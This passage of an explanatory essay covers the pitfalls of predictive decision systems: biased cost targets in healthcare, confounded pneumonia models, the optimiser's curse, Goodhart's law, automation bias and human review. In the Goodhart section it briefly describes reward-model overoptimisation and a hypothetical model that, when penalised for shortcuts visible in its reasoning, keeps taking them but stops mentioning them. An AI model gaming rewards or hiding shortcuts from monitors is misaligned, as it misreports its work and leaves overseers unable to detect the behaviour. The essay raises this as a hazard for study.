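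The researchers also had the patients' diagnoses and test results, so they could compare the health of people with the same score. At the threshold for the top 3%, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

The product did not use race as an input, and it accurately predicted each patient's medical costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 in the next year and white patients $4,995. But sick people cost money only if they get treatment, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A more accurate prediction of cost would therefore still have understated how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including the difficulty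 poorer patients have in getting to appointments and Black patients' lower trust in doctors.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only the target.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
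| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a different target can achieve than the paper's best-known figure, which is larger. In that calculation, the Black share of the top group would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if the hospital kept replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The calculation uses the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no program knows in advance.

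Cost was an understandable target because saving money was one of the scheme's aims, insurers already had the figures, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten such products by how well they predicted cost. When the researchers told the manufacturer what they had found, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

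The doctors who made the final choice corrected very little of this. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

More data does not fix a wrong target and can make its effects worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), which returns to the same case, argues that builders with a flawed target should sometimes leave inputs out. If people who live near a hospital visit it more often but are no sicker than anyone else, adding distance to the model improves its predictions of cost but also ranks them above sicker people who live further away. Comparing possible targets takes less data than one might expect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health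 Care* describes a method that identified the least biased of the three targets in the table using data from 1,024 patients, though someone still has to propose the better target before it can be compared.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used eight methods, from logistic regression to a neural network, to build models from the records of 9,847 hospital patients, and tested them on 4,352 others. The target was whether the patient died in hospital, and the methods did about equally well. For each model, fewer than 1.5% of the 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk died.

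One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) shows how badly this method failed when it aimed at accuracy alone. The most accurate set of rules classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but it called 98.9% of them low-risk, and 422 of those died. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group. The researchers achieved this by counting each death in that group as 30 times worse than an unnecessary "high risk" label. The resulting rules classified only 44.6% of patients correctly. They called 35% of patients low-risk, and 15 of those died.

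People could read these rules, and in one of the project's datasets they found a strange one: pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a shorter account of the project, adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get help earlier.

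The model had estimated

*P*(death | asthma, the care such patients usually get)

while a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs

*P*(death | asthma, sent home)

Suppose pneumonia patients with asthma have a 5% risk of death when treated in intensive care and a 25% risk without it, compared with an average of 11% for all pneumonia patients. (The asthma figures are invented.) A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients is perfectly calibrated on hospital records, but a doctor who follows it will send home some of the people in most danger. Validating the model at another hospital would not reveal the problem if that hospital also put its asthma patients in intensive care.

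On one dataset the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team decided against using the network on patients. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the team could fix that by changing the weight. They could have repaired the neural network for asthma too, but they worried that it might contain other patterns of the same kind, perhaps about pregnant women, that nobody could see.

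Caruana and colleagues later built a model that showed the effect of each factor as a separate graph. On Cooper and colleagues' patients its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy there. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Reading a model this way is useful, but it catches only the patterns that look odd to a doctor. A doctor would not notice a factor that raises the risk a little in the model but should raise it a lot. The more thorough remedy is data on patients treated at home. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that their hospital records could not show what would happen to low-risk patients at home, and planned to check their model in a study that included some patients treated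 there.

### Why an accurate prediction may not say what to do

An action is worth taking if it changes the outcome, so the quantity that matters is

benefit = *P*(bad outcome | no action) − *P*(bad outcome | action)

A risk model estimates at most one of these two terms. Take two invented students and a college with one place for tutoring.

| | Chance of dropping out without tutoring | With tutoring | Benefit |
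|---|---|---|---|
| Student who plans to move to another city | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Student who is failing mathematics | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

A perfect risk model puts the first student at the top of the list, and the college wastes its place.

Using student data to guide support has had mixed results in colleges and schools. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. It also cites a study that found Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect on students. The Wisconsin predictions were accurate, so the problem was probably what schools did with them.

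Some decisions need only a prediction. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues gave the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella, which depends on whether it will rain but has no effect on the rain. Deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial is fairly similar, since people in jail can't miss a court date and the judge mainly needs to predict what they would do if released. However, jail can also make people lose their jobs and make later offences more likely.

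A prediction can mislead even when the action has no effect on what the model predicts. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the example of a driver with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summed up in a number *x*. The driver should switch routes at about *x* = 1. A straight line fitted to all the data predicts costs well on average but puts the switch at 4, while a line with a much worse overall fit puts it in the right place. Builders can avoid this by fitting the model to the cost of the resulting decisions:

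decision loss = cost of the route chosen − cost of the best route

This helps most when the model is too simple for the data, like the straight line here. If the model can represent the true relation, ordinary fitting usually needs less data.

### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) develop these problems into a general argument. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Burgess's parole score had the same purpose, though he added up his factors by hand. The definition excludes programs that apply fixed welfare rules or imitate past human decisions.

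Developers promise that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient, but Wang and colleagues argue that they fail by these standards. Proxy targets, distribution shift and the difficulty of predicting people's lives all reduce accuracy. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess defendants, can draw on 137 facts about a person, yet a formula that uses only two is about as accurate. People also learn to game the scores. The systems are less efficient than promised because a fair system has to let people challenge its decisions, and handling appeals properly takes up much of the time that automation saves.

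Their objection about fairness rests on arithmetic. With sensitivity *s*, positive predictive value *v* and base rate *p*, the share of harmless people whom a system wrongly flags is

false positive rate = *s* × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose that, in each of two groups, a system flags 60% of the people who go on to reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. If half of the first group reoffend, the system wrongly flags 40% of those who don't. If a fifth of the second group reoffend, it wrongly flags only 10% of those who don't. No adjustment can make all three rates equal across the groups while their reoffending rates differ, unless the predictions are perfect.

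Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight of them against seven objections. They found at least some evidence for every objection in every case, and concluded that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise. The eight are not a fair sample, because the researchers picked systems that institutions widely used to make serious decisions. They also make clear that much of their evidence is partial or circumstantial.

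Human decisions have most of the same flaws. Judges and admissions officers also rely on proxies, and they can't foresee people's lives either. The arithmetic of false positives applies to a judge as much as to COMPAS. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, but in their seven objections they do not measure how much better or worse it is than the systems they criticise. Where researchers have made that comparison, people have often done badly. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues calculated that New York judges who ranked defendants by a model's predictions could have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. This was a simulation, and real judges might not have followed the ranking, but the possible gain is large enough to take seriously.

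Judges differ in the mistakes they make, so a defendant may be luckier with another judge, while a widely used model repeats the same mistake everywhere. But a model's mistake is easier to find and correct. Changing what the model predicted removed most of the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues had measured, and there is no similar way to change the habits of thousands of doctors. It seems right to make developers prove that a system works, as Wang and colleagues want, but the test should be whether it does better than the existing process, which should face the same questions.

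For that process, Wang and colleagues suggest simple published categories, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, as alternatives to one person's judgement. A lottery makes most sense when the differences between candidates' scores are mostly noise.

### The optimiser's curse

Noise does particular damage when someone chooses the highest score. Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects. Each estimate *X*ᵢ is the project's true value μᵢ plus a random error that averages zero, so no single estimate is biased. The company picks the project with the highest estimate. If *j* is the project that is truly best, then

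average of the highest estimate ≥ average of *X*ⱼ = μⱼ ≥ average true value of the chosen project

Suppose a decision-maker has unbiased estimates of what several projects are worth and chooses the project with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the project that is truly best, and the chosen project is worth no more than the best one. So on average the chosen project is worth no more than its estimate, and usually less. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

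Its size is easy to work out for ten projects that are all truly worth 0, with errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The chance that all ten estimates fall below *x* is Φ(*x*)¹⁰, where Φ is the normal distribution function. At *x* = 1.5 this is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. Half the time, then, the best-looking project appears to be worth more than 1.5. The average is

∫ *x* · 10 φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁹ d*x* ≈ 1.54

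where φ is the bell curve itself. The disappointment grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly.

| Options, all truly worth 0 | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If the projects' true values are far apart, the decision-maker usually picks the best one, and the disappointment is smaller. Smith and Winkler's original figures for this case were wrong because of a simulation error, but the corrected figures they published in 2007 show the same pattern.

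The remedy is to move every estimate towards the average before choosing. If true values vary around a mean *m* with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the best estimate of a project's value is

*m* + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (*X*ᵢ − *m*)

For the ten worthless projects, τ is 0, so every estimate shrinks to the mean of 0 and nobody is disappointed. The company doesn't know τ in advance, but it can roughly infer it from the variance of the estimates, which should be about τ² + σ². If the estimates vary no more than they would from errors alone, there is no evidence that the projects differ.

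Shrinking the estimates lowers expectations without changing the winner when all are equally noisy, but it can change the choice when some are noisier than others. Let *m* be 5 and τ be 2. A new kind of project has an estimate of 10 with an error of 4, and a familiar one has an estimate of 8 with an error of 1. The corrected values are 6 and 7.4, so the familiar project is the better choice. The correction needs sensible values of *m* and τ, and a company that has never tried anything similar may have little to base them on.

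*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions that its author co-wrote a paper with much the same analysis, published a year after Smith and Winkler's. The paper has been cited three times in 20 years, which the post attributes partly to its title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees".

### Optimised portfolios and equal weights

Investment is a severe test of optimisation because the estimates are so noisy. In the standard theory, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, the best amounts to hold in each asset are

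*w* = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹ μ

where μ lists the assets' expected returns above the safe interest rate, Σ describes how much their returns vary and move together, and γ is the investor's dislike of risk.

If two funds both have an expected return of 5% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.95, the formula divides the money equally between them. If the estimated return for one rises to 6%, the formula puts 227% of the money into that fund and bets 127% against the other. With ten years of data, the estimated difference between the two returns has a standard error of two percentage points, so a one-point gap may well be chance, but the formula makes no allowance for this.

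DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 portfolio rules against putting the same amount into every asset. They used seven sets of monthly returns, and each rule chose a month's weights using only earlier data. None of the 14 did consistently better than equal weights. One measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation. For a set of American industry sectors, the best weights chosen with hindsight had a monthly ratio of 0.38. Markowitz's formula, applied to past data, achieved 0.08, and equal weights achieved 0.19. The researchers calculated that with 25 assets the formula would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat equal weights.

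Dawes had found the same thing in graduate admissions, where equal weights beat fitted ones on new students. But the portfolio test is stronger evidence against optimisation, because several of the 14 rules already shrank their estimates and still did not reliably beat equal weights. Kritzman, Page and Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that the test had relied on short records, which gave expected returns no sensible investor would believe. They found that optimised portfolios did better than equal weights with longer records or plausible assumptions. The two results are compatible, because optimisation can help an investor who has good estimates but harms one who trusts poor ones.

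### Goodhart's law and current AI

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. Wang and colleagues quote the popular version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Write the measure as *M* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is what people want and *E* is everything else that affects the measure. Choosing the option with the highest *M* favours a high *V*, but it favours a high *E* too. If *V* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of *M* brings on average

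variance of *V* / (variance of *V* + variance of *E*)

points of *V*, which is the shrinkage factor again. In the optimiser's curse, *E* is random error, and more data reduces it. In the hospital scheme, *E* was the gap between what patients cost and what they needed, which stays the same however much data there is.

People can also raise *E* on purpose. Wang and colleagues mention applicants who fill their CVs with words from the job advertisement, and borrowers who open store cards to improve their credit scores. They also describe a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Critics objected that patients whose kidneys failed early would have a better chance of a transplant, which would give patients less reason to look after their kidneys. Few patients would probably have acted on this, but the objection was one reason the proposal failed.

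Companies that use language models face the optimiser's curse whenever they test several versions and pick the one that scores best. Suppose a company tries ten sets of instructions for a model on 200 past cases, and each set has a true accuracy of 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best will score about 75% on average, but it will still be right only 70% of the time with customers. Testing the winner on another 200 cases would give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

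Developers face a harder version of this problem when they train language models partly with a reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores from one large reward model as correct and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller ones. Those scores kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

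A penalty can go wrong in the same way. Developers read a model's written reasoning to check for bad behaviour, such as taking shortcuts instead of doing a task properly. If they penalise every shortcut mentioned there during training, the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them. If mentioned shortcuts fall from 30% of tasks to 10%, while unmentioned ones rise from 10% to 25%, the total falls only from 40% to 35%. Developers who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would think the model had cut them by two-thirds, and would also have lost much of their ability to detect the shortcuts that remain.

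Measures of human work have the same weakness when AI makes the measured part easy. Suppose a company's programmers write twice as much code with AI but release only 25% more software. This can happen without anyone gaming the figures, because writing code is only one step towards a release, and testing or deciding what to build may now take up more of the time. But a manager who judged AI tools by the amount of code would greatly overestimate the company's gain. Releases are also a proxy, since a company can release software that hardly anyone uses.

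## People who trusted or ignored the advice

A model with the right target and good local data can still fail to help, because many systems only advise a person, who then decides what to do. That person may follow wrong advice or dismiss correct advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted how often 46 dermatology doctors followed wrong advice or ignored correct advice. The advice came from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites its sources. Each doctor answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors also judged whether any of the cited sources supported CORA's answer.

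| | Doctor saw support in a source | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

A doctor can't see directly whether advice is right. There are only signs, such as a convincing citation, and wrong advice sometimes has them too. Anything that makes doctors readier to accept advice on the strength of such signs will therefore tend to make them accept more wrong advice along with the right. (The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the table doesn't prove that citations caused the switching.)

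Whether more trust helps depends on how often each situation comes up:

change in accuracy = *P*(person wrong, advice right) × share who switch − *P*(person right, advice wrong) × share who give in

In this study, the first situation arose in 171 of 736 cases and the second in only 48, so it was better to trust CORA. The counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of cases. If the doctors had accepted every answer, they would have beaten the 82.6% they actually achieved, but they would also have accepted all 92 of CORA's wrong answers.

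### The cases left for people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge thought automation made it hard for people to avoid either trusting bad advice or ignoring good advice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when something unusual happens.

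Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something has usually gone wrong. But skills fade without use, and people learn how a plant behaves only by running it and seeing the results. An operator who only watches also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant's state. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had gained from manual work, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

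Operators struggle to monitor an automated system because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor it for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if managers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because they have no good way to tell which of the computer's decisions to reject.

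In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Some of her argument applies only to fast physical processes, since a doctor reading a recommendation usually has more than a few seconds to think. Her points about practice and attention apply to any job in which a person supervises a machine that is nearly always right.

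### The flight-simulation experiments

In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how an automated aid affects attention. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever one of 100 events occurred. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

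The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 41% of these on average, while students without it missed 3%. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 65% of these instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Skitka calls missing an unannounced event an omission error and following a contradicted instruction a commission error.

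The students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid was right often enough to make up for the new errors it caused. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the results as an alarming sign about modern cockpits. A cockpit designer may still reject such an aid if the missed events are the ones that crash aircraft.

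Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 other students. Neither adding a second crew member nor putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction made a difference, and telling students that they must check each instruction did not significantly help. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. That makes sense, because people can check an instruction they receive but have no cue when the system fails to give one.

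Professional pilots made such errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Some pilots remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so a supervisor can't rely on asking people whether they checked.

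### Why doctors ignore alerts

Drug-safety alerts warn prescribers about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and similar risks, and the usual worry is that prescribers pay them too little attention. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. A high override rate isn't necessarily negligent, and can be reasonable if the harms the alerts warn about are rare.

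Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and a system flags nine of them along with 198 (20%) of the 990 safe ones. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would override 198 of the 207, or 96%, which is the highest override rate that van der Sijs and colleagues found. Nurses at Michigan were in a similar position, because most of the first Epic sepsis model's alerts were false.

Alert fatigue may lead a doctor who has correctly dismissed 22 alerts to dismiss the 23rd without reading it. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts to American doctors treating outpatients. The doctors overrode just over half of the alerts, and reviewers judged just over half of a sample of those overrides appropriate. That share was 92% for overrides of allergy warnings but only 12% for overrides of warnings about patients with poor kidney function. We can therefore learn little from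 an override rate alone about whether doctors are ignoring the wrong alerts.

Fewer alerts can prevent more harm even if they miss more cases. If doctors heed 30% of the nine correct alerts in the example, they avoid 2.7 dangerous prescriptions. If a stricter system gives only seven correct alerts but doctors heed 70% of them, they avoid 4.9. Tamblyn and colleagues (2012) tested better-targeted alerts in a randomised trial with 81 family doctors and 5,628 older patients on psychotropic drugs, which can cause falls. Some doctors got standard commercial alerts. The others saw each patient's estimated risk of injury and how it would change with a different drug or dose. Their patients had slightly fewer injuries than the patients of doctors with standard alerts, a difference of 1.7 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2).

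Forcing doctors to comply is riskier. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that made it very hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Doctors complied with 57% of the alerts, against 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

### People and AI together

People who work with AI usually do better than people who work alone, but that doesn't mean they do better than the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that had measured all three. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

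*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

People with AI beat people alone by 0.64. Against whichever was better, the person or the AI, they fell short by 0.23.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. The combination beat both, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI, but trailed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

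| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Because of the optimiser's curse, their comparison slightly overstates the performance of the better of the person and the AI, but a gap of 0.54 seems too large to explain that way.

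The same three researchers have since had AI agents find, read and code the newer experiments, all of them on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, although only 171 comparisons included the AI alone. Better models have not eliminated this shortfall. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of a task, but this may be because those experiments differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

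*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a randomised trial with 50 doctors. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model did well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but the doctors still did not outperform the AI alone. When an AI is more accurate than the people using it, the possibility that they catch its worst mistakes would be a better reason to let them make the final decision than their average accuracy.

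### Doctors given flawed advice

Several experiments have planted mistakes in the advice to see whether people would follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience helped, but not nearly enough to make these radiologists a reliable safeguard.

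Training in AI did not stop doctors from being misled by wrong advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis, worked through six written cases. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

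If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. In ordinary use, where perhaps one answer in 20 is seriously wrong, the same loss would lower the average score by only 1.4 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given partly flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 doctors, tested a warning system. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on three other language models' ratings of its advice. The advice again contained planted errors in half the cases, and doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher. But planted errors are easier for other models to catch than ChatGPT's own errors, which those models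 may also make.

The form of an explanation also affects how people use advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a model explained its reasoning step by step. When the model instead listed possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, the radiologists followed more of its wrong suggestions.

### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

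These experiments concern mistakes people make while the AI is advising them, whereas Bainbridge's worry about lost practice concerns what happens when it is off. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight suspicious growths. The AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared the three months before it was introduced with the three months after.

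| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. They think that doctors who had become used to the AI concentrated less without it.

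There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. This would also explain why doctors found fewer than before even with the AI on, which is harder to explain by lost skill alone. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the AI only partly made up for the doctors' decline. If so, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

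Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. If they were busier and hurried, they would have found fewer growths even if their skill had not declined. The detection rate also fell by 15 points among the five female doctors, who had started with a much higher rate, but by only 3 points among the 14 men. Some of the fall may therefore reflect an unusually good first period followed by an ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

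The 19 doctors had on average more than 27 years of experience, so a change in attention is more plausible than a loss of skill in three months. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter on the study, suggest that doctors may have shifted their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. They recommend regular sessions with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it, much as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. In their reply, the Polish researchers said their study was meant to generate hypotheses. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a later review, mentions a prospective trial in which doctors' skills neither improved nor declined. The Polish study is weak evidence for loss of skill, though the worry remains reasonable, particularly for trainees who never learn to work without AI.

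### Human review as a safeguard

Organisations often respond to concerns about a system by promising that a person will check its decisions. The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies requiring such oversight of government algorithms, and argued that people mostly can't do the checking required of them. The promise then makes a faulty system look acceptable, and front-line staff are blamed for its errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

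In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety practices, but prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was plainly at fault, but the design was too, because it depended on one person watching an uneventful road for hours. Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why people can't do that.

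Review can even add errors. If a system is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of the wrong decisions but spoils a fraction *o* of the right ones, review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*

If a system makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 3% of the right ones removes eight errors and adds 29. The reviewer would break even by wrongly changing about 0.8% of the right ones. Review could still be worthwhile if the eight errors were much more serious than the 29.

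Removing human review can make things worse, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme dropped staff checks on welfare debts. The evidence suggests that review works best when the reviewer is better at the task than the system, or knows something the system doesn't, such as what the patient said that morning. Having the right information on the screen is not enough, since Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges and still made mistakes. Reviewers also need time to look, and the authority to overrule the system without a lengthy justification. Recording their own answer before seeing the system's may help, although the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted.

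An organisation can measure *c* by planting known errors in a reviewer's work, as airports do by adding images of weapons to luggage scans. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures would make operators distrust the system, so the planted errors should be rare. Without such a test, the organisation can't distinguish a reviewer who approves everything from one who checks carefully and finds nothing wrong.

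A pilot in Utah has a more explicit review plan than most. Since October 5, 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review (2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a bad choice. Neither the company nor the state seems to have published results by early December.

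Even if the doctor saw the AI make no serious mistakes with the first 100 patients, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above 3%. An AI that made a serious mistake with 3% of patients would still have about a 5% chance of making none in the first 100. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the limit would fall to 0.6%. Both limits assume that the doctor notices every mistake, and they double if the doctor notices only half. The weekly sample is weaker evidence still. If it contained 20 prescriptions and 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, it would include a wrong one in fewer than one week in five.

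Reducing review as evidence accumulates is sensible, and if Bainbridge is right, a doctor who has approved hundreds of good prescriptions in a row will probably be paying less attention anyway. But a patient count measures experience with one version of the AI and one group of patients. Full review should resume if the company changes the model or starts to attract different patients. The doctor could also choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice. The two choices would then be independent, and Utah could look for mistakes where they differ.

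## Automated decisions in public benefits

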